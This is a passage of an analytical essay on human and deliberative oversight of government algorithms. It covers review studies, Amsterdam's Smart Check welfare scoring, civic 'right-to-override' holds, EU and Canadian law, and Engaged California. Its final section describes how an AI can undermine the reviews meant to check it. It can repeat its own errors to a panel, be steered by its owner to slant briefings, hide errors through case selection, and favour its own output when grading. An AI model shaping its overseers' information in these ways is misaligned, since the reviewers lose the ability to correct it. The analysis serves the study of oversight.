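Recommendations can also sway judges in close cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency raised the rate of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably, a judge who releases someone on the software's advice can cite that advice if the person commits a crime. Such a judge may have little faith in the software, so training her to distrust it wouldn't help much.

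Police seem to believe algorithms more readily than judges do. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining the word. He argues that nearly all the research shows people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and often introduce their own biases.

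He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, acknowledged that a commercial risk score called COMPAS was imperfect, but allowed judges to consult it at sentencing on the understanding that they would use their discretion. If judges use that discretion badly, the safeguard that justified allowing the tool doesn't work. The official who makes the final decision may then take the blame for a failure that began with the vendor or the agency.

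This is a strong argument against assuming that oversight works, but the evidence is more mixed than Green's summary. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment in which people predicted reoffending more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the alternative is an unaided official or unsupervised software.

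Green wants government agencies to publish their reasons for adopting an algorithm, along with evidence that any human oversight they propose will work, and to wait for public review and approval before using it. By "human oversight" he means one person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision, which he distinguishes from people's councils and public task forces. His critique therefore doesn't rule out deliberation about whether and how to use an algorithm, though his evidence doesn't show that deliberators would do this well.

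An agency could collect some of the evidence he asks for cheaply. It could mix old cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, some with good advice and some with bad, and estimate *d* and *f* directly by counting how many of each they overturn. It would need many cases with good advice, because even a small change in *f* matters when the system is accurate.

### Reviewers who could check the answer

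A study published after Green's survey gives a more encouraging result. When a creditor sues over an unpaid debt and the debtor doesn't respond, an American court can issue a default judgment in the creditor's favor. In Los Angeles, debtors respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's papers. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

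*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, with a human involved in every decision. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim made too late. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have sent the creditor back to fix errors.

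The researchers then built an assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on, and tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed cases alone, with up to ten minutes for each case. Students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time. They caught most of its mistakes, although they accepted some on requirements they would probably have judged correctly on their own.

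The accuracy figures for five of the seven requirements show what the students added to the AI and what it added to them:

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
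| Judgment requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

In most rows, students with the AI did slightly better than the AI alone, so they removed more errors than they introduced. In the last row, they introduced more than they removed. These differences are small, and Worledge and colleagues don't claim that they are statistically significant. The gain over unaided students is much larger, and this is the comparison that matters to a court that won't let software decide by itself.

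This probably went better than bail because the students could check the assistant's answers. If the assistant gave the date of the last payment as 4 December 2022, a student could click on the quotation and read the date. A bail judge has no document to check for whether a defendant will come back to court. The students' biggest time savings were mostly on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact, and the researchers suggest using such tools where it is quicker to verify an answer than to find one.

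These results call for caution because the students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff have. Serious defects were also rare, with only six of the 204 case reviews in each group involving a break in the chain of ownership, and students missed half of those with or without help. The assistant used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. A newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes, which would help the court but, by the arithmetic above, would also make it harder for reviewers to add anything.

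### What discussion might add

The judges, police officers and law students in these studies all decided alone, so the studies did not test deliberation. The results may give some idea of what individuals bring to a panel, but discussion could cancel out their mistakes or spread them.

Using several reviewers can reduce errors even without deliberation, at least in theory. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the AI's wrong decisions and wrongly reject 5% of its right ones, and a decision is overturned only if at least two of them reject it. If their mistakes are independent, the majority still catches half of the wrong decisions but overturns only about 0.7% of the right ones (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). For the AI that errs in 2% of cases, this review lowers the error rate to 1.7%, whereas a single such reviewer would raise it to 5.9%.

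This calculation is about voting and would apply even if the three never spoke. It also depends heavily on their mistakes being independent, which is unlikely when all three have just read the same recommendation from the same software. Any benefit from discussion has to come from something else, such as bringing out a fact that only one member knows or a flaw in an argument that the others had accepted.

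Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups with individuals. They recruited people online to predict whether real defendants from Florida had reoffended within two years, using eight facts about each defendant and the prediction from COMPAS. After some practice cases with feedback, 93 people judged six defendants alone. Another 233 judged six defendants in 92 groups of two or three, talking in a chat room until everyone agreed. COMPAS was right about 56.7% of the defendants in the pool, which left many errors for people to correct.

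| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overturned (*d*) | 47% | 32% |
| Right advice overturned (*f*) | 37% | 24% |
| Ratio *d*/*f* | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Final accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the software more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 68% of its wrong advice, compared with 53% for individuals, but they also rejected less of its good advice. These effects nearly cancelled out, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. With a tool this weak, the formula requires a ratio of about 1.31 for review to improve accuracy. Both individuals and groups were close to that ratio, so their decisions were about as accurate as the software's.

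Judging from the chat logs, groups relied on the software partly to reach agreement. Many opened their discussion with its prediction, and some used it to settle disagreements. One group that was stuck followed the prediction after a member proposed that they "just go with the machine". A rule requiring consensus gives people a reason to do this, since they can't move on until they agree. A panel that could record a split vote would have less need to use the prediction as a tiebreaker.

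Some results favored groups. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points. But groups and individuals didn't differ significantly on the study's other measures of fairness. Groups that rejected wrong advice were more confident than individuals who did the same. Thirteen groups whose members had shown contrasting views about race and the seriousness of charges relied less on the software, but they weren't more accurate, and the sample is too small to prove much.

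The experiment tested deliberation under fairly unfavorable conditions. The participants were anonymous strangers earning 40 cents for each correct answer. They couldn't question the defendant, hear a witness or ask how COMPAS worked. Everyone in a group saw the same eight facts, so nobody had special knowledge of the case to contribute. The experiment shows that putting people in a chat room doesn't by itself protect them from bad advice. It is much weaker evidence about a panel that hears a claimant and has a morning to consider the case.

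One remedy is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's advice. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, used this approach in an experiment at Delft University of Technology with 256 people working in pairs. Each pair planned three trips, and for each trip had to choose the most efficient of ten routes. Partners first chose separately, then compared their choices in a chat. After that, they received the AI's advice, which was right for two of the three trips, and discussed a final answer.

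The researchers varied how many constraints the pairs had to consider and whether they got exact information or only ranges and probabilities, for example about traffic. Final answers were slightly more accurate than first choices in every condition. With few constraints, average accuracy rose from 76% to 79%, and with many, from 55% to 62%. The study had no group of people who worked alone with the AI's advice, so it can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the advice. Some pairs may also have improved only because one partner had been right from the start.

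With exact information, pairs were right 91% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI. With uncertain information, they were right only 51% of the time and would have done better to copy the AI's answers. They also agreed with the AI less often when information was uncertain, which is when its advice would have helped them most. This fits the contrast between default judgments and bail. People seem to correct software well when they can check its answer against definite facts, but poorly when they have to outguess it about something uncertain. The studies differ too much to establish this firmly, but it is a sensible guide to which individual decisions are worth sending to a panel.

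### When the panel corrects a rule

The experiments with judges, students and groups all test people on one case at a time, which may be the wrong task for a deliberating panel. The fraud software described earlier overstates risk when a family has recently moved. Suppose it makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and 120 of them come from flagging families only because they moved. Caseworkers would have to catch each of those 120 errors separately, and they would also change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

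A panel could instead suspect the rule and ask the agency to rerun old cases without it. Suppose this clears the 120 families but misses 30 frauds that the rule had caught. Errors would fall from 200 to 110, and the panel would know this before anyone changed the software. The test would be only as reliable as the agency's records, which may contain little about people it never investigated. But a panel that judges families no better than the software could still order this test if one member knows, or has heard from a claimant, that people move for ordinary reasons, and the other members take the point seriously.

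A wrong conclusion about a rule would also make many decisions wrong at once, which is a reason to test the change and spend longer on it than anyone could spend on a single case. Chiang's groups did not have to evaluate rule changes, so their results don't show how well a panel would do it.

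## Whether anyone must act on what the deliberators conclude

A panel can find a bad rule, test a better one and be right about both, and the agency can still thank it warmly and change nothing. Whether the agency can get away with this depends on what the panel has the power to do. The main powers, from weakest to strongest, are these:

| Power | What the agency must do | If the agency does nothing |
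|---|---|---|
| Advise | Receive the conclusion | The system keeps running |
| Demand reasons | Accept the conclusion or explain publicly why not | The system keeps running, but the agency has broken a duty |
| Impose a hold | Suspend the system for a set time | The agency is in breach if the system runs before the hold expires |
| Override | Replace the system's decision with the panel's | The system's decision no longer counts |
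| End the system's use | Withdraw the system | The agency has no authority to run it |

The biggest step is from demanding that an agency give reasons to putting its system on hold. An agency that ignores advice, or takes a year to reply, can keep using its system in the meantime. A hold suspends that use, which gives the agency a motive to answer quickly.

The order is only rough, because powers also differ in how many decisions they cover. An override usually replaces one decision, while a hold stops all of them. A tribunal that cancelled one Robodebt debt had complete power over that debt but could not cancel the others.

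### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for social assistance in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm that would score every application and eventually replace the caseworker in choosing whom to investigate.

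Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the algorithm and data on how it scored real applicants. Their investigation, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam agree on most of the story but differ on how well the system worked.

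In autumn 2021 the developers presented Smart Check to the participation council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. They explained its purpose, its data and their analysis of bias, and answered questions. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

It gave three main reasons. It thought using year of birth, among other details, as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And it objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

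The city continued with the project. The developers removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. These changes addressed much of the first objection but very little of the second, because a system with fewer variables still scores everyone to find the 3%. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right, but an agency could say the same of almost any group its system affects.

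In May 2022, two months after the advice, the city ran its first model. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases until it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. They also found that the caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

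The elected city council had the power to end the project, but its members heard about it only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing rather than asking them.

### Two accounts of the pilot

The pilot began in April 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. An official checked each flag before anyone opened a full investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

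The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, wrongly flagging fewer people. The evaluators couldn't determine from the bias test whether the model discriminated.

The reporters concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective. They found that it flagged more people, although the city had wanted it to flag fewer, and was no better than a caseworker at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. The model was biased again, but in the other direction, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In their own analysis, the reporters also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city hadn't tested for.

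The accounts of Smart Check's accuracy are hard to reconcile. If it flagged more people than caseworkers did and wrongly flagged fewer, it outperformed them, which contradicts the claim that it was no better than a caseworker. For example, if caseworkers flag 100 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and the algorithm flags 120, 45 of them wrongly, the algorithm has correctly flagged 75, compared with the caseworkers' 50. Either the city and the reporters made different comparisons, or one of them is mistaken.

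The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. The model flagged only some of the 1,600 applications, so the figures could show a difference between men and women that was still too small to rule out chance. De Koning, who wanted perhaps another year of testing, conceded that the city couldn't definitely say the system wasn't discriminating.

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm proved heavily biased. A council committee discussed the evaluation in February 2024, and two parties asked for a technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed with the alderman's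 decision.

### Whether the deliberation corrected anything

The participation council did achieve a small correction. Its members explained why they objected to certain variables, and the developers removed those variables from the rule before it was used on any applicant. But the council could only advise, so the developers could accept only the part of the advice that let them continue.

It's harder to credit the council with ending the system. Twenty months later the city did what the council wanted, but only after the pilot had gone badly. If the test had found no bias, the city would probably have continued against the council's advice, as it had already done once. The council's objections may have made officials more worried about bias, but the developers were already looking for it, since they had presented a bias analysis at the first meeting.

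The city council was the last body to deliberate, months after the pilot had ended and after the alderman had made his decision. It had the strongest power of the bodies involved and could formally have asked for more testing, but it only confirmed what had already happened.

Stronger powers for the participation council would have made a difference in 2022. If the council could have demanded reasons, the city would have had to defend scoring every applicant to find the 3%. A three-month hold imposed in March would still have been in force in May, when the first model turned out to be biased. Ending the project would have saved at least part of the roughly €500,000 the city estimates it spent, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte, but the city might then never have discovered its own caseworkers' bias.

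The city has done little with that discovery so far. Caseworkers are again choosing whom to investigate, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the participation council, says the council always said that the existing process discriminated. The city discontinued the council as of 2024.

### A civic board that can impose a hold

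Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, designs a stronger power for residents. Rashid Mushkani, a researcher at the Université de Montréal, is concerned with software that runs electricity grids, heating in public buildings and traffic lights. He proposes three levels of intervention:

- **Level 1, up to 4 hours.** The engineer on duty may stop the software if there is an immediate danger.
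- **Level 2, up to 72 hours.** A designated city official may pause it when a measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses an agreed threshold.
- **Level 3, up to 30 days.** A standing civic board with community members may suspend it when the harm is material, persistent or systemic. The board's action comes with a public notice and a requirement for a plan to reduce the harm.

Any resident may file a request. All three levels of the "Right-to-Override" are essentially holds, despite the name. The city can't simply switch off a power grid, so engineers must prepare and test a safe fallback for each system in advance. The fallback for traffic lights is a fixed timetable that gives pedestrians a turn in every cycle. For electricity, it is a rota of power cuts with a limit on how unevenly they fall.

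One of the measures that can trigger a hold is the disparity ratio. To calculate it for a power shortage:

1. Divide the electricity that a designated group went without by the amount it wanted.
2. Do the same for everyone else.
3. Divide the first result by the second.

If the group loses 6% of the electricity it wanted and everyone else loses 5%, the ratio is 1.2. Mushkani uses 1.2 as an example of a trigger and leaves each city to choose its own through deliberation. Other triggers include 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day, such as when a lift is out of service.

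He tested the scheme in simulations. In one, a grid can't meet demand for a day and has to cut some customers off. The original software optimises for an objective that puts customers with medical or accessibility needs at a disadvantage. The fallback takes over when the ratio passes the limit or when these customers' supply falls close to their minimum.

| | Total cut (MWh) | Protected customers (MWh) | Everyone else (MWh) | Disparity ratio |
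|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 76.51 | 49.72 | 26.78 | 5.61 |
| With the fallback | 76.51 | 14.22 | 62.29 | 0.69 |

The total cut is the same, so the fallback only changes who bears it. Judging by the ratios, protected customers account for about a quarter of demand. They bore 65% of the cuts under the original software and 19% with the fallback.

An even split would have cut about 19 MWh from protected customers, so the fallback favours them. Everyone else loses power at 1.45 times the protected customers' rate (1 ÷ 0.69), which would exceed the trigger if they were the designated group. Favouring protected customers is easy to defend if a power cut would stop someone's breathing machine, but it is a value judgment, and the ratio protects only groups that someone has designated.

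The result also depends on the period over which the city measures harm. Mushkani offers a short proof that if the fallback keeps the ratio under the limit at every step, the ratio stays under it over any longer period. That is true if each group's share of demand stays constant, but not in general. Suppose protected customers want 10 MWh at midday and everyone else wants 90, and the fallback cuts both by 10%. In the evening each group wants 50 MWh, and the fallback cuts both by half. The ratio is 1 both times. Over the day, however, protected customers lose 26 of the 60 MWh they wanted, or 43%, while everyone else loses 34 of 140, or 24%, so the ratio is about 1.8, well above the limit. A civic board would therefore need to set the period as well as the limit.

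### What the simulations leave out

The other simulations also look good. In one, a community centre's heating turned down at 20:00 although older people stayed until 22:00. An intervention removed those two hours of discomfort and used about 1% more energy. In another, at a set of junctions, pedestrians' median wait fell from 90 seconds to 56, while vehicles' average delay rose by 6 seconds.

These simulations test the fallbacks but not the deliberation. A fallback starts when a number crosses a threshold, and no simulated board hears evidence, disagrees or reaches a decision. In the electricity simulation, a rule meant to share power cuts more fairly does so, but this doesn't show whether a board would choose a good threshold or use its 30 days well. Mushkani describes the simulations as stylised and the data as synthetic, and leaves field trials to future work.

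It is also somewhat unclear who would impose a hold. The proposed policy requires an official's decision or a board resolution for levels 2 and 3, but in the algorithm that implements it, the software chooses the level, applies the fallback and then starts a review. An automatic switch makes sense during a power shortage, because no board could meet in time. People would then deliberate beforehand about the threshold and afterwards about what happened, but another piece of software would make the decision in between.

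Under Mushkani's Deliberative Audit Method, residents' organisations and engineers would meet before a system goes live to work through imagined scenarios, watch a trial in which the software runs without controlling anything, and rehearse an emergency. The city would then publish its reasons for going ahead. After an incident, reviewers would look for causes without assigning blame, and the city would report what it will change. Municipal staff and groups representing older people, disabled people and tenants of subsidised housing helped Mushkani develop the materials, but they didn't endorse the particular thresholds.

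The method could be adapted to welfare, but Amsterdam's experience shows two difficulties. The obvious fallback for Smart Check was the caseworkers, who had a bias of their own, and a hold does little for applicants if the fallback is no better than the system. Thirty days may also be too short, since a hold that began when the participation council gave its advice would have expired before the city ran its first model. Mushkani doesn't specify who decides on day 31 whether the plan to reduce the harm is good enough, and if the operator decides, it can simply wait for the hold to expire.

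### Standing deliberative cells

Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), develops the idea of a "deliberative cell", a standing body for AI systems that cities use to assess and design public spaces. It would have 12 to 18 voting members, most of them chosen by a lottery balanced to reflect the city's population, with a few seats for interested groups. City staff could advise but not vote. Members would be paid and could get childcare and translation.

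The cell would meet every three months and after events such as a cluster of complaints. It would keep a public register of the values the city uses to judge a system, separating those that people broadly agree on from those still in dispute. A disagreement log would record who disagreed and why, so that a later official couldn't present a divided view as a consensus.

In most situations, the cell has less power than the civic board in the earlier proposal. It can block a project at an early stage, for example if the plan reduces contested values to a single score without justification. Once a system is running, the cell mostly recommends pausing, revising or permanently ending it, and a committee of the city council makes the major decisions. This fits Lafont's objection to panels that decide for everyone else, but it brings back the problem of advice that nobody has to follow.

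Mushkani writes that the framework has validity "only when its procedures can change an institutional decision", and warns that a city could complete every document and workshop without changing anything. He proposes attaching each document to a named official, a decision and a consequence. No city has yet tried the whole arrangement through a cycle of purchase, use, complaint and withdrawal.

### What the law gives, and to whom

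Existing law mostly gives powers to individuals, officials and regulators. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on the third exception, which requires the authorising law to contain suitable safeguards, but these may differ from the safeguards in the first two cases.

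The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions that involve human reviewers. With Smart Check, one official checked the flag, a second investigated and a third made the final decision, so the city could say that it wasn't automating decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A welfare office whose staff nearly always follow the score might therefore fall under Article 22.

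The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits:

- Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them.
- Under Article 26, organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
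- Under Article 86, a person whom a decision significantly affects can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The oversight duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. The right to an explanation is in another part of the Act but covers the same listed systems, so people may get little use out of it before the end of 2027.

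Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. A department must rate a system's impact from I to IV before using it, and at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. The department must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. At level II and above, it must obtain an expert review and publish at least a summary of it.

None of these laws gives a deliberating group the power to pause, override or end a system. The AI Act's closest provision to joint review requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, but they must do so separately. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, when assessing risky data processing, but only "where appropriate". In Canada, a government advisory board can serve as the expert reviewer if the department chooses it,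 but it can only advise.

Groups have some rights to start a process. A non-profit organisation can bring a GDPR complaint on a person's behalf, and anyone, including an organisation, can complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act. That authority's strongest power is to order a system off the market. A welfare union's complaint could lead to such an order, but the union would have no vote on it. Mushkani similarly concludes that no existing instrument fully specifies who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a system, and on what evidence. A city or country that wants a civic board with the power to impose a hold would have to write that power into its own rules.

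### What authority Engaged California has

Recent public deliberations on AI have had little formal authority. One of the largest is Engaged California, a state programme that asks residents to discuss public questions online. In 2026 it first opened to the whole state and asked about AI's effects on work and the economy. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), anyone could answer questions and suggest ideas, and a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would then discuss them live. Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) shows that the first phase ran from 7 May to 2 July.

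The state published a report in October. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the ideas with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The recommendations "will help guide policy decisions".

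An executive order in May went a little further, saying that departments "shall incorporate, to the extent practicable, the findings" (quoted in Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). Although "shall" sounds like a duty, each department presumably decides what is practicable, and nobody outside it has an obvious way to object.

A law the state enacted in September makes the programme permanent from 1 January 2027. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026), defines deliberation as a structured dialogue that produces recommendations to "inform" services and policies. The California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version, lists duties for agencies to help with outreach and supply information, but none to act on the recommendations or respond to them.

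The law does require the state's Office of Data and Innovation, which runs the programme, to report to the legislature each year on whether the state implemented earlier recommendations and whether they helped. This gives Engaged California's recommendations slightly more force than pure advice, because legislators will find out if an agency ignores one. But the agency doesn't have to explain itself, and the office writing the report has an interest in showing that its programme works.

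Advice can still have an effect. Jeffery Marino, the office's director, and Micah Weinberg, who helped design the programme, write in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that an earlier round is visibly shaping decisions. In that round, more than 900 people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires weighed 19 policy options. Marino and Weinberg point to underground power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. These are plausible successes, but a state might well have done all three after a fire without consulting the public. The claim would be more convincing with evidence that officials had planned something else before they read the recommendations.

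Engaged California also had no particular AI decision to correct. It shows how much authority a government has been willing to give a public deliberation on AI, which was less than a civic board would need to block a single fraud score.

### The case for organised groups

Some political scientists would say that giving convened forums more formal power does not address the main problem, because those in power listen to people they will have to deal with again. An official can outlast a mini-public, which disbands after a few days, but a union, party or congregation will still be there at the next election and can offer or withdraw support. Its members are loyal to one another and have interests at stake, which advocates of mini-publics tend to treat as a defect. These critics think such interests keep people involved long enough to bargain, lose some arguments and come back.

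Their example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and organisations, and about 500 child-care centres. It helped to win a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a majority of one in the state senate. A year earlier, the US Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion, which angered some of the coalition's members and pleased others. Its former director says the coalition survived because its leaders had spent years meeting regularly and negotiating their differences. Forty strangers who had deliberated for only a long weekend would probably struggle to stay together through such a disagreement.

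In another example, Americans argued for about a decade over the algorithm that determines who gets a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but had to make room for patients and donors' families. Nobody got everything they wanted, but most of those involved could accept the result. The deliberators were people with a stake in the outcome who met repeatedly, not a random sample.

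The Amsterdam case gives this objection some support. The participation council included people from organised groups, but the city had created it and could discontinue it. Van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, and the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union of benefit recipients, dates from the same decade. Neither group needed the city's permission to exist. Robodebt also gives the objection some support, because it ended under pressure from litigation after advice and hundreds of tribunal rulings had failed to stop it.

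But people harmed by an algorithm often struggle to organise. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged might know only that an investigator had asked for her bank statements, and would have no way to find others in her position. Companies that sell scoring software, by contrast, know they have a stake and can afford lobbyists. If power goes to whoever is best organised, the losing bidders for a road contract will probably do better than the villagers who live beside the road. A random sample at least includes people who don't belong to any organised group.

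Organised groups also need information. A welfare union, however large, can't make an agency hand over its error rates unless the law requires it. A civic board with access to the files could publish those rates, and the union could keep asking about them after the board's hold had expired. The critics themselves allow convened forums a subsidiary role. For AI decisions, one way to combine forums with organised groups would be to let the groups demand a review and require the agency to answer both them and the board before it switches the system back on.

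## How an AI can shape the deliberation meant to check it

A board with the power to suspend a system is still a poor check if the system, or one much like it, has prepared everything the board reads. The argument behind this worry runs:

1. Reviewers can find a system's fault only if their conclusion doesn't depend on that fault.
2. AI increasingly supplies what deliberators read, hear and write.
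3. An AI that helps deliberators may share the fault of the system under review, or have an owner who wants the fault to stay hidden.
4. Therefore, the review may repeat the fault it should find.

AI already supplies some of this material. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes AI tools that sort thousands of contributions into themes. Engaged California, which Weinberg helped design, used such tools. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a land-use dispute.

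Reviewers can't avoid the system altogether, because they need its scores, records and error rates. But they can be partly independent of it. For example, a panel that gets error rates from the agency but hears directly from claimants could still discover that those rates are wrong.

### The same system, a similar system or a determined owner

Under Rama's November plan, Diella would supervise both the technical specification and the evaluation of the bids. Suppose it misreads a requirement for road surfacing and marks down the best bid. If an appeal panel then asks Diella to summarise the file, it will probably repeat the error and give the panel a clear, confident but wrong explanation of why the bid failed.

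A second AI may share the first one's fault. The benefits office described earlier had investigated younger claimants at five times the rate of older ones, so its records showed five times as much fraud among them. If the panel asked an unrelated AI to check the fraud score against those records, the AI could truthfully report that the records supported the score. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so a second model may miss the same errors as the first.

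An AI's owner can also use it to steer reviewers deliberately, even when the AI works as intended. When a panel reviews a contractor's fraud-scoring system, the contractor wants to keep its contract and the agency wants to defend its decision. Either could instruct the panel's AI assistant to emphasize the frauds caught and say little about the families wrongly investigated. Weinberg points out that a few private companies control most of the infrastructure for AI-assisted deliberation, so people with no democratic mandate choose which voices it highlights.

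### Why a bigger panel doesn't help much

A large panel may not correct for a bad briefing. A dozen people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but they may well do so if they have all read the same thing.

Suppose each member estimates how many honest families the fraud score flags. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of *n* estimates then has variance

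σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the panel is worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 12 carries the weight of 12/(1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 2.8 independent opinions.

| Members | Worth if ρ = 0 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
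| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between panel members' errors is ρ, the panel is never worth more than 1/ρ independent opinions, however many people join. When the correlation is 0.3, that limit is about 3.3. The correlation would be 0.3 if, for example, 30% of the variance in members' errors came from a briefing they had all read and the rest came from separate mistakes.

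The 0.3 correlation is an assumption, and a briefing by a human official would produce some correlation too. The formula also describes averages of estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. It overstates the panel's accuracy in one respect, because it treats the shared error as equally likely to go in either direction. If a contractor slants the briefings, the error will go in the same direction every time the panel meets.

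### Choosing the members and the cases

Software can influence a panel before it meets by choosing who sits on it. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that fills a panel's demographic quotas while keeping everyone's chance of selection as equal as possible. It also describes a case that Alnemr has criticised, in which the Global Assembly, a worldwide citizens' assembly on climate change, used an algorithm that excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness. These states are among the places that climate change affects most.

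Even a fair lottery can shape a deliberation by leaving some groups out. If 8 billion people have an equal chance at 100 seats, a country of a million people has about a 1% chance of getting one. A benefits panel that mirrored the whole city could also have no members who had ever claimed benefits. Somebody has to decide whether fairness means equal chances for individuals or a voice for those with most at stake, and the software can make that choice look technical. These examples aren't evidence of an AI choosing sympathetic reviewers for itself, and a published lottery rule is easier to inspect than most of the influences discussed below.

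The choice of cases for review can cause more problems. Suppose the fraud software makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 150 of them come from a rule that it applies with complete confidence. If the agency sends the panel only the 500 decisions about which the software is least certain, the panel will see none of those 150 errors. It might correct the other 50 and be satisfied with its work.

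The agency could have an AI grade the decisions and pick out the bad ones, but AI graders have biases too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. If the same model made and graded the decisions, it might fail to flag the cases in which an official had been right to disagree with it.

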